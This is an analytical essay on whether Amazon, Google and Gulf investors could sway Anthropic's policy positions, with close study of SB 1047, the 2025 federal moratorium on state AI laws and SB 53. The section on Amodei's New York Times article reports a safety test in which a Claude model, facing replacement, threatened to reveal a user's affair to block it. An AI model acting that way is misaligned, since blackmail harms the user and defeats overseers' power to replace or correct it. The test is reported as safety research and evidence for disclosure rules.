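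A right to be consulted is weaker than a vote, but it gives an investor a regular chance to complain. The right may even cover policy stances that the trustees would hear about late, since a bill requiring safety tests could plausibly count as a significant business issue. The relevant text is redacted, so it is unclear whether Google could have insisted on discussing such a bill.

On 19 November 2024 the CMA concluded that Google did not have "material influence" over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under British merger law. Google had neither votes nor a board seat, and its agreements did not require its consent for any of Anthropic's decisions. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights and might want different things from Google. Anthropic bought computing from more than one company and sold its models through several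 channels. The CMA also read a large volume of internal documents, which showed plenty of contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters, but no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when it set its commercial policy.

This last finding is unusually useful because few outsiders ever see such documents. Under the CMA's guidance, a company's reluctance to pursue strategies that might upset an investor is a possible sign of influence, which is close to anticipatory restraint. But the regulator examined commercial policy, meaning how Anthropic ran its business and set its strategy. It did not test whether Google had affected the company's letters to legislators.

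One of its reasons, that Anthropic has two powerful investors rather than one, also carries less weight for legislation. Amazon and Google compete in cloud computing, so each has reason to resist a change in Anthropic's business that favours the other. But both build large AI models and could dislike the same safety bill, in which case their rivalry would protect Anthropic much less.

The CMA ruled out material influence by Google, the smaller supplier, but did not decide whether Amazon had it. Amazon was then Anthropic's primary cloud provider, with consultation rights similar to Google's and a right to hear first about a possible change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA considered whether these added up to material influence but closed the case because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small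 for the law to apply.

Anthropic welcomed the Google decision and called itself "an independent company", the East Anglian Daily Times reported. The American study of January 2025 shows in more detail how independence and close ties coexisted. FTC staff demanded documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic about the three partnerships between them. The staff made no finding of illegal conduct, and they anonymised much of what they found, so many of the terms below may describe Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI rather than either of Anthropic's.

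In at least one partnership, the cloud company had the right to consult and to receive advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. One cloud company received weekly revenue data and customer updates from its partner, and another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs. Through these terms, an investor can learn a great deal about the developer and, in one case, restrict when it releases products. None of the terms in the study gives an investor control over the developer's public advocacy. FTC staff added that the companies had used their rights to varying extents.

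The study also reported that Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. When Amazon invested its first $4 billion, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon. FTC staff called this circular spending. A cloud company that invests this way gains a customer as well as shares, and much of its cash returns as revenue. One of the cloud companies listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

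### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Sovereign funds have no chips to sell to Anthropic, so their main leverage is the money they could put into its next funding round. Amodei had seemed reluctant to take money from some of them. Anthropic refused Saudi investment in 2024, according to an earlier CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. He had also argued that democracies must set the terms for introducing powerful AI to the world, partly so that authoritarian governments could not overpower them and partly to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries. The Decoder discussed that argument alongside the memo he sent to Anthropic's staff on Slack in July 2025, which WIRED had obtained.

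In the memo, Amodei announced that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He argued that Anthropic would find it harder to stay at the frontier of AI without Gulf capital. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns* reports that he estimated the capital available in the region at more than $100 billion. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) had put the total Anthropic had raised by December 2024 at $11 billion. Amodei proposed to sell the Gulf investors narrow financial stakes that gave them no say over the technology.

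He conceded that the money would probably enrich dictators. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote. But he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business. He also conceded that investors who might put money into later rounds would gain some soft power, which could make it harder to refuse them other things. He proposed taking what money the company could get without granting them those things, and holding firm if they asked for more.

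Critics saw a company abandoning its principles when they became expensive. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the memo with Anthropic's founding promise to put safety first and said its leaders' position had changed dramatically. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, also called it an ethical reversal, but allowed that the dilemma might be unavoidable for an AI company. That dilemma is roughly the case for taking the money. If a careful company refuses it and loses its place at the frontier, a less careful one may take the lead, perhaps with the same Gulf investors. On this view, a passive shareholding also leaves democracies in charge of the technology, so Amodei's earlier argument still stands.

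The defence is reasonable, but the need to stay at the frontier could justify almost any source of money and almost any concession that the source requests. When the company refused Saudi money the year before, the issue had also been funding, not control of the technology, so the memo is hard to describe as consistent with its past conduct. Amodei made little attempt to do so and presented it as a compromise that he regretted.

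The memo is evidence that a need for capital can change a company's standards before any particular investor asks. The trust had two of the five directors at the time, and nothing in the public reporting suggests that it prevented or delayed the change. But the standard Anthropic relaxed was about whose money to accept. The company did not announce a softer position on AI legislation or on chip exports to the Gulf, issues in which an investor might have had a direct interest.

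No sovereign investor is publicly known to have sought influence over Anthropic's policy stances, though MGX had some reason to try. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee described MGX as owned and controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, a senior member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family who also chairs the Emirati AI company G42. In 2025 MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, paying with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family. The staff wrote that the deal enriched the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff.

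An investor with such ties might well prefer that Anthropic not quarrel with the administration, but that would not prove that MGX applied any pressure. By 2026 MGX's contribution was a small part of a large pool, so a threat to stay out of the next round would have been far less alarming than Amodei had feared in 2025.

### How dependent was Anthropic?

By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that thezvi quotes, calculated from these figures that Anthropic had used up only $9.4 billion since its founding. The company needed Amazon's and Google's early money because it could not have known that revenue would grow so quickly. But two years later it could have returned Amazon's entire $18 billion and kept more than $110 billion.

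Anthropic's future spending commitments are much larger. The Tech Portal, citing the November version of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September and about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The commitments are almost seven times that cash. They are also well above the $518 billion in computing commitments that Reuters had reported, probably because they include leases and newer contracts.

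Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of this total within twelve months. It has enough cash to cover that even if it sells nothing, and revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter amounts to $67.8 billion a year. The later payments are the difficulty. If they were spread evenly over nine years, they would come to

($895.4 billion − $69.8 billion) ÷ 9 ≈ $92 billion a year,

or about 35% more than the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It would also have to pay its staff and other costs. The real schedule is uneven, as some contracts end in 2029 and others in 2036, but the calculation shows that Anthropic has staked its future on continued growth. It needs computing capacity to serve more customers and needs those customers in order to pay for the capacity.

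The commitments to its own investors are only part of the total. The Bloomberg report gives these minimum amounts:

- At least $114.5 billion to Google by 2033.
- $110 billion to Amazon by 2036.
- $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

Anthropic must pay them whether or not it uses the capacity. Together they account for about 30% of the $895.4 billion, and the two largest investors account for a quarter. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's specialised AI chips, which Google and others would supply between 2028 and 2031. This would raise Google's share.

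Anthropic is due to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business and a direct rival, up to $120.5 billion under contracts that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. thezvi cites a Wall Street Journal report of up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia's chips. Anthropic therefore relies on Nvidia's chips even under contracts with other companies, and the two had quarrelled over chip exports.

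Anthropic depended on the computing industry as a whole, but "dependence" is too strong a word for its relationship with either Amazon or Google alone. In 2023 it relied on Amazon as its primary cloud provider and on Google for most other needs. By 2026 it had added Microsoft, SpaceXAI and several smaller suppliers, but it still could not easily switch suppliers. FTC staff warned that contracts and technical differences can make it expensive for a developer to change clouds, and a model that runs efficiently on one company's chips may need a lot of work to run well on another's.

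Anthropic has also come to depend more on its partners for customers. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the share of revenue coming through Amazon's and Google's clouds rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. With Microsoft included, the share was 48% in the first half of 2026. The cloud providers kept about 16% of these sales in 2025, and at the end of that year they were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed.

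### Equity and supply as levers

An investor who refuses to buy more shares does little harm if someone else will buy them at nearly the same price. In a hypothetical case, Amazon objects to a policy stance and withholds a $5 billion investment, and Anthropic sells the same shares to other investors at a price 2% lower. The refusal costs Anthropic about $100 million, less than 0.1% of its cash. Anthropic might not need to sell the shares at all. It could also borrow, though at a higher interest rate than safer companies pay, because its credit rating is BB+, one notch below investment grade.

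The same threat would have been much more serious in 2024. By the end of that year, Amazon had pledged $8 billion, almost three quarters of the $11 billion that Notice.co counted as Anthropic's total funding. During the summer, when California's legislature was finishing SB 1047, Amazon had not yet agreed to the second half of that $8 billion. Equity funding probably gave investors strong influence then. That influence weakened as Anthropic found more investors, and by the time of the listing, any one investor's refusal would probably have mattered little.

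Selling existing shares isn't a major threat either, for now. Holders of more than 0.5% agreed not to sell for up to 365 days after the listing, with some exceptions. Once Amazon and Google are free to sell, they could push the price down, but they would then receive less for their own shares. The buyers would gain votes, though the founders would still outvote them with 50.1%.

Supply works differently because Anthropic cannot replace a data centre as quickly as it can replace a shareholder. After a disagreement over legislation, the three cloud providers might recommend their own models first, send fewer salespeople to promote Claude or give Anthropic lower priority when chips ran short. Anthropic earned roughly $7.8 billion through them in the first half of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a month. Losing a tenth of these sales for a year would reduce revenue before fees by about $1.6 billion,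 16 times the cost of the refused investment in the invented case. Profit would fall by less because Anthropic would also spend less on computing.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud partners could favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It added that the partners can see its prices and commercial terms, and that relying on a few of them could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing. Prospectuses routinely include commercial warnings like these, and Anthropic did not cite a case in which a partner had punished it for its politics. But a partner could also disadvantage Anthropic in these ways for political reasons.

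Long contracts reduce the danger that a supplier will withhold promised capacity, since doing so openly would invite a lawsuit. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon's quarterly report describes a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing power. If Amazon delivered late, Anthropic could lose access to credit as well as capacity, but Amazon would also delay its own cloud revenue.

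Amazon has more to lose through its shares. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion, according to Asianet Newsable, so the stake was worth around $158 billion at the listing price. If a supply dispute cut the price by 10%, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper. Its contract with Anthropic brings in an average of $11 billion a year. Few AI bills could cost Amazon enough to justify such a dispute.

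A supplier's threat to withdraw computing capacity is more credible if it can resell or reuse that capacity, even though carrying out the threat would reduce the value of its shares in the AI company. In documents that FTC staff reviewed, one cloud company reasoned that if its AI partner ran out of money, it could sell the infrastructure built for that partner to other customers or use it internally. The same would be true if the partner became a political nuisance, especially when chips are scarce. Google, for example, could use the capacity for its own models.

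Amazon and Google are therefore least likely to use their power as suppliers by cutting Anthropic off. A cutoff would be expensive and visible, and it would probably draw attention from the competition regulators, who had already examined both partnerships. Small favours are easier to withdraw. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether an executive gave Anthropic a later delivery slot because of its position on a bill or because another customer had offered more, and Anthropic itself might not know. That uncertainty could make it cautious about subjects on which Amazon and Google agree.

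## 2024: "support if amended" on California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill to regulate large AI models. Amazon and Google might well agree on such laws. Google and several technology trade groups opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for a long list of changes, got roughly half of them, and then told the governor that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

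### What the bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and the Senate approved it 32–1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed both houses in late August. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that further trained a covered model came under the bill only if that training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Few start-ups would therefore have had direct duties.

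The developer of a covered model would have had to:

- write and follow a safety and security protocol, and publish it with trade secrets and dangerous details removed
- be able to promptly shut down the model's training and every copy under the developer's control
- test before release whether the model could cause "critical harm", and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
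- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and other harms of similar severity. The attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the first fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later fines could reach 30%. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, those limits would be $20 million and $60 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model.

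The bill would also have required companies that run large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's computing. Amazon and Google sell such capacity, so the bill would have regulated them both as Anthropic's suppliers and as its competitors.

### The letter of July 2024

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, to register what California's legislature calls a "support if amended" position. The company promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed. It said it might or might not support the bill if they made only some of them, and would not support it as it stood.

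Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the requirements that developers of the largest models have a plan for catastrophic risks, tell the public honestly how it works and have an incentive to make it effective. Anthropic already had such a plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and considered having one a reasonable burden for any company that could spend $100 million on training one model.

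Anthropic wanted to remove most of the state's power to act before any harm occurred. At that stage the bill required testing good enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, and the state could seek large penalties from a developer even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, and that officials who had never built the kind of model the bill covered could easily prescribe the wrong ones. Its own leaders had spent months drafting their policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

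Anthropic instead proposed holding developers liable after harm occurred. Each developer would choose the contents of its own protocol, and the state could step in early only if the developer failed to publish or follow it, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer can't realistically prevent a terrorist from misusing its product, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse. The company also thought its approach would appeal to people who doubt the risks, since they could skip the precautions and accept the liability if a catastrophe followed.

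This argument is weaker for the catastrophes the bill was about than for accidents a company could afford to pay for. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage, and that $300 million of precautions would remove the risk. The precautions are worth buying, because the expected damage is $1 billion. But a company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million and it has a financial reason to skip them. A regulator could require the precautions in advance, but only if it knew what they were, and Anthropic doubted that it would.

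### What the legislature changed

The Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August. The table sets Anthropic's main requests beside the version that passed.

| Request in July | In the final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Partly met: fines need harm or an imminent threat, but courts can still order compliance with the whole bill |
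| Consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a proposed agency | Met, though the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Delete the rules on uniform pricing of computing and AI models | Met |
| Delete the customer checks by computing providers | Not met |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol, and leave out contractors' staff | Not met |
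| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Met |
| Replace deletion of a model as a remedy with secure storage | Partly met: the bill no longer names deletion |
| Count an adapted model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: $10 million |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from critical harm, and drop the catch-all category | Not met, though federal contracts take priority where they strictly conflict with developers' duties |
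| Expect less detailed and reproducible records of tests | Not met |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not met |

Legislators also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence cases and the one Anthropic had used in its proposal. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, which Fortune (2024) reported as the removal of a new state regulator, but kept the Board of Frontier Models. The bill became stricter in one respect, because the final version made audits compulsory from 2026. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier plan to require them from 2028.

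Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" and believed they had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

### Amodei's letter to the governor

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter signed by Dario Amodei. Amodei described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. He wrote that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

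He listed honesty about safety protocols as the first benefit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all voluntarily adopted similar protocols, but other companies had not, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its protocol or its test results. He also expected companies to do better safety research because their liability would be tied to the quality of their protocols.

He worried most that the state could still intervene too early, through either a court order or the rules for auditors. He listed the customer checks, reporting deadline and whistleblower provisions under miscellaneous issues, and thought the burdens would be manageable if officials used restraint. He wrote that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

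Amodei's letter gave Newsom the bill's pros and cons to help inform his decision and asked for restrained enforcement if it became law, but did not ask him to sign it. Amodei thought the bill was probably beneficial and could easily have asked for a signature, so the omission was presumably deliberate. The letter helped the bill's supporters but left Anthropic free to say that it had never endorsed the bill.

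Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He feared that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models would give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in high-risk settings. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that it might have to act without Congress.

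Newsom objected to the bill's focus on large models. Anthropic had accepted that focus and had even asked that the state be able to raise the computing and cost thresholds so that fewer models would qualify. The amendments Anthropic had obtained had little to do with his objections and did not win his signature. He would probably have vetoed the stronger July version too.

### What investors and competitors wanted

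Google publicly opposed the bill. Alice Friend, its head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote in June to Assembly members and the Newsom administration that the bill would undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). In another letter, which The Markup quotes, Google warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

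Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that an Assembly committee listed Google as opposing the bill unless amended. Formally, this is close to Anthropic's "support if amended", since both companies were asking for changes. But Anthropic became more favourable after it got some of its changes. Google may have too, but its letters date from before the August amendments.

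The evidence that Amazon opposed the bill is much weaker than the evidence for Google. Transformer listed Amazon among the companies that either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a trade group that did, such as TechNet or Chamber of Progress. But Anthropic was on the same list, and Transformer cautioned that members do not necessarily share their group's view, so membership alone does not show that Amazon opposed the bill. Amazon probably did dislike it, since the bill imposed duties on computing providers.

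The trade groups opposed the bill in their own letters from the start. In March, Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation. After the amendments, it still signed a joint request for a veto, which is reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto on 6 September, objecting to "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability", intrusive customer checks and mandatory shutdown powers. Anthropic had hoped its amendments would win over more of the bill's opponents. These groups still opposed it, although legislators had adopted only part of Anthropic's plan.

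OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) argued that only the federal government should regulate the largest models, because the risks concerned national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that the company "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a supporter of the bill asked whether OpenAI would back the same text as a federal law, and suspected that the company's stated objection was not the real one.

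Meta objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist" and to the burden on developers who give their models away, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, circulated a letter signed by more than 130 founders, which warned that vague wording could "kill California tech". Both firms held stakes in OpenAI, so their letters are poor evidence of what Anthropic's venture investors wanted.

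Some of Anthropic's requests match these complaints. It shared Meta's view that reliable safety standards did not yet exist, and it wanted to delete the customer checks that the California Chamber of Commerce attacked. But it disagreed with the opponents about liability, which drew some of their strongest complaints. It wanted developers to share responsibility when other people used their models to cause catastrophes, and it welcomed the final bill for moving in that direction. It also rejected OpenAI's advice to leave regulation to the federal government.

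Anthropic's most suspicious requests were to delete the pricing rules and the customer checks. Both applied to cloud companies, so deleting them would have helped Amazon and Google as sellers of computing. Anthropic argued that the customer checks duplicated federal requirements and that the pricing rules, which also covered AI models, had little to do with catastrophes. Those reasons were plausible without any investor's involvement. Amodei then judged the bill probably beneficial even though the customer checks had survived. If Anthropic had been acting mainly for its suppliers, he would have had reason to object to the checks more strongly.

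### Support or dilution?

Critics can point out that Anthropic praised the aims of a safety bill while asking legislators to remove much of its force. Zeff reported that the amended bill gave California less power to hold AI companies to account, and the headline credited Anthropic's advice. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, goes further and writes that Anthropic "publicly opposed" SB 1047 but endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53 a year later. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That is harsher than Amodei's letter, which described the protocols as flexible, with their details left up to the companies.

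In Anthropic's defence, it moved from criticism to qualified support while much of the industry stayed hostile. The amendments kept compulsory protocols and liability, and the bill's author found them reasonable. Amodei's letter also came at a useful time, a week before the Assembly voted. It stands out in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, which said technology companies had "largely balked at the bill".

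"Opposed" is a roughly fair description of Anthropic's position in July, when it refused to support the bill as it stood, but it is wrong for late August. The defenders' claim that the company changed its mind is also misleading, because the bill changed more than Anthropic's position did. Anthropic had said in July what changes it wanted, and after getting about half of them it partly endorsed the bill. It did weaken the bill, but it then gave the weakened version more help than Google or OpenAI did.

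Commercial interest partly explains Anthropic's position. Anthropic told Newsom that companies like itself could manage the bill's burden, and the law would have forced less careful competitors to adopt plans resembling its own. But Google and OpenAI already had such plans and still opposed the bill, so low compliance costs can't fully explain why Anthropic took a different view. Its customers and staff may have cared more about its reputation for safety, or its founders may have been more worried about catastrophes.

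### Did investors test the stance?

Google, a major investor in Anthropic, said publicly that it wanted the bill changed or stopped, and Amazon, another investor, probably agreed. This does not show that either company wanted Anthropic to take the same position, or cared much whether it did.

Amazon had the means to pressure Anthropic through its cloud services and the second $4 billion it had not yet promised, and Google through its right to consult Anthropic's management. Google and Anthropic revised the side letter containing that right in the same month as Amodei's letter, which may be a coincidence.

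Outsiders can see no sign that investors weakened Anthropic's stance. Google's objections were public by June, and Anthropic was more favourable to the bill in August than in July. If an investor tried to turn it against the bill in between, the attempt failed. However, the published evidence can't rule out that Anthropic held back in advance to avoid annoying Google and Amazon. That might be why it chose a conditional position in July over an outright endorsement, and why Amodei stopped short of asking the governor to sign the bill.

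No public evidence links any investor to either letter. Anthropic did not mention its investors in them, and the reasons it gave are consistent with its published views on safety policy. In 2024, Britain's competition regulator found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google in its commercial policy, but the regulator did not investigate lobbying.

The trust probably does not explain the stance, since it had elected only one of the four directors by that summer. The trustees may have advised on the letters, but nobody has reported that they did. The founders could have taken the same position without them, and Amodei signed the more favourable letter himself. The board probably did not need benefit corporation status to justify the stance, because Amodei told Newsom that the cost would be manageable.

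## May to September 2025: opposing the federal moratorium and endorsing SB 53

Newsom's veto left California without a law on the largest AI models, and in 2025 Wiener tried again with a narrower bill, SB 53. While the legislature was working on it, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws. Amazon and Google lobbied for the moratorium, according to press reports. Anthropic opposed it, and in September became the first large AI developer to endorse SB 53.

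### A ten-year bar on state AI laws

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bar, usually called the moratorium, on 13 May 2025 as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The full House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The AI section was about 450 words long, and at least one member missed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill and could have defeated it by voting no, wrote, "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there", according to PolitiFact.

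The proposed federal moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* lists the exemptions, which included laws that make AI easier to deploy and general laws that don't single out AI. The House also exempted laws with criminal penalties. A state could still have punished fraud committed with a chatbot, but it could not have enforced a rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as such.

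States would have remained free to pass new AI laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell wrote in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that they were unlikely to do so if they could not enforce them. The existing laws at risk included Colorado's rules against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, California's requirement that developers describe their training data, and possibly Tennessee's protection of singers' voices from AI imitation. SB 53 would almost certainly have been unenforceable too, because it places documentation and reporting duties specifically on AI developers.

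Supporters of the moratorium feared that companies would have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that the moratorium would help small companies. He also argued that states with their own rules resist any federal law that would replace them, and blamed this resistance for the failure of a federal privacy law the year before. If he was right, a pause would have made a national AI law easier to pass, but it could just as well have made one harder to pass. Companies that dislike state laws have a reason to accept a federal law that overrides them, and the moratorium would have overridden those laws for ten years without requiring anything of the companies in return.

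The Senate could pass the budget bill by a simple majority, but its Byrd Rule required the provisions to be mainly about spending or revenue. The House had attached the moratorium to $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise its systems with commercial AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, attached it to federal broadband money instead. Under his first version, a state that kept enforcing its AI laws would have lost access to a $42.45 billion programme. He later called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and said it would affect only $500 million of new broadband money.

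Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed with Cruz. She wrote in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the revised text let the agency that runs the programme take back money it had already committed to states and attach the new condition when recommitting it. A state due 2% of each sum would have given up $10 million to keep enforcing its AI laws under Cruz's reading, and roughly $850 million more under Cantwell's.

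Opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. She then abandoned the deal, saying it could let "Big Tech" go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later.

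The moratorium was less unpopular than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove it, leaving Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator to vote to keep it. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, supporters gained little by voting for a provision that was going to lose. When Anthropic came out against the moratorium in June, the House had passed it and the White House's technology advisers backed it.

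### Amodei's article in the New York Times

Amodei argued against the moratorium in a June 2025 *New York Times* article, which The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes at length. He found the motives for it understandable, including the wish to avoid inconsistent state laws and to keep up with China. But he called a ten-year bar "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might fundamentally change the world within two years. He also objected that Congress had no plan of its own, so blocking state action could leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy.

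Amodei illustrated the risks with one of Anthropic's tests. The company told a Claude model that a newer one would soon replace it, and gave it access to a user's emails, which revealed an affair. The model threatened to forward the emails to the user's wife unless he called off the replacement. Anthropic had published this result voluntarily, and Amodei wanted the law to require disclosures like it.

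He proposed a federal transparency standard instead of the moratorium. Developers would have to adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies and explain how they planned to reduce the risks. They would also have to disclose what they had done in response to test results to make sure a model was safe. Congress could then use this information to decide whether to regulate further. Until Congress passed the standard, states could enact narrow transparency laws, which the standard could later supersede.

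So Amodei accepted preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, as long as it came with a federal standard. The moratorium would have imposed preemption first and left the standard for later. This puts him closer to Amazon and Google than the headline suggests. They could probably have lived with the law he described, since it required documents that Google, at least, already produced in some form, and it included nothing like SB 1047's customer checks.

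Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) set out the proposal in more detail on 7 July, six days after the Senate vote. It suggested limiting the rules to the largest developers, for example those with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Each would publish a safety plan and, with every new model, a summary of its tests. Lying about following the plan would be illegal, so existing law would protect an employee who exposed the lie. Anthropic was willing for a state or Congress to adopt the framework.

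### Amazon and Google on the other side

Lobbyists for large technology companies, including Amazon and Google, spent June pressing the Senate to adopt the moratorium, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. That claim came from unnamed sources, but Chip Pickering, a former congressman, confirmed part of it on the record. He heads INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and he had lobbied for the proposal on their behalf. He called it "the right policy at the right time for American leadership".

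Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Bellan (2025), in *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill*, named OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz among its supporters.

None of these reports quotes Amazon or Google endorsing the moratorium in its own name. The closest statement came from Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, who told Bloomberg that month that regulation of any kind "tends to retard progress". Even so, the evidence about Amazon is much better than it was for SB 1047. Microsoft and Meta matter less here because Microsoft did not promise to invest in Anthropic until that November, and Meta was a competitor with no known stake in it.

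This is the clearest early case of Anthropic and its largest investors taking opposite sides on a public question. Both investors could put pressure on Anthropic through their cloud businesses, and Google also had the right to consult its management. A dispute with wealthy shareholders was especially risky that summer because Anthropic wanted much more capital and would soon seek it from investors in the Gulf.

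The article was also inconvenient for the moratorium's supporters, because a trade association's warnings to senators about the burden on AI companies are less convincing when the head of a leading AI company tells them to vote no. Anthropic kept its position afterwards. It published its framework in July and in September endorsed SB 53, the kind of state law the moratorium would have blocked.

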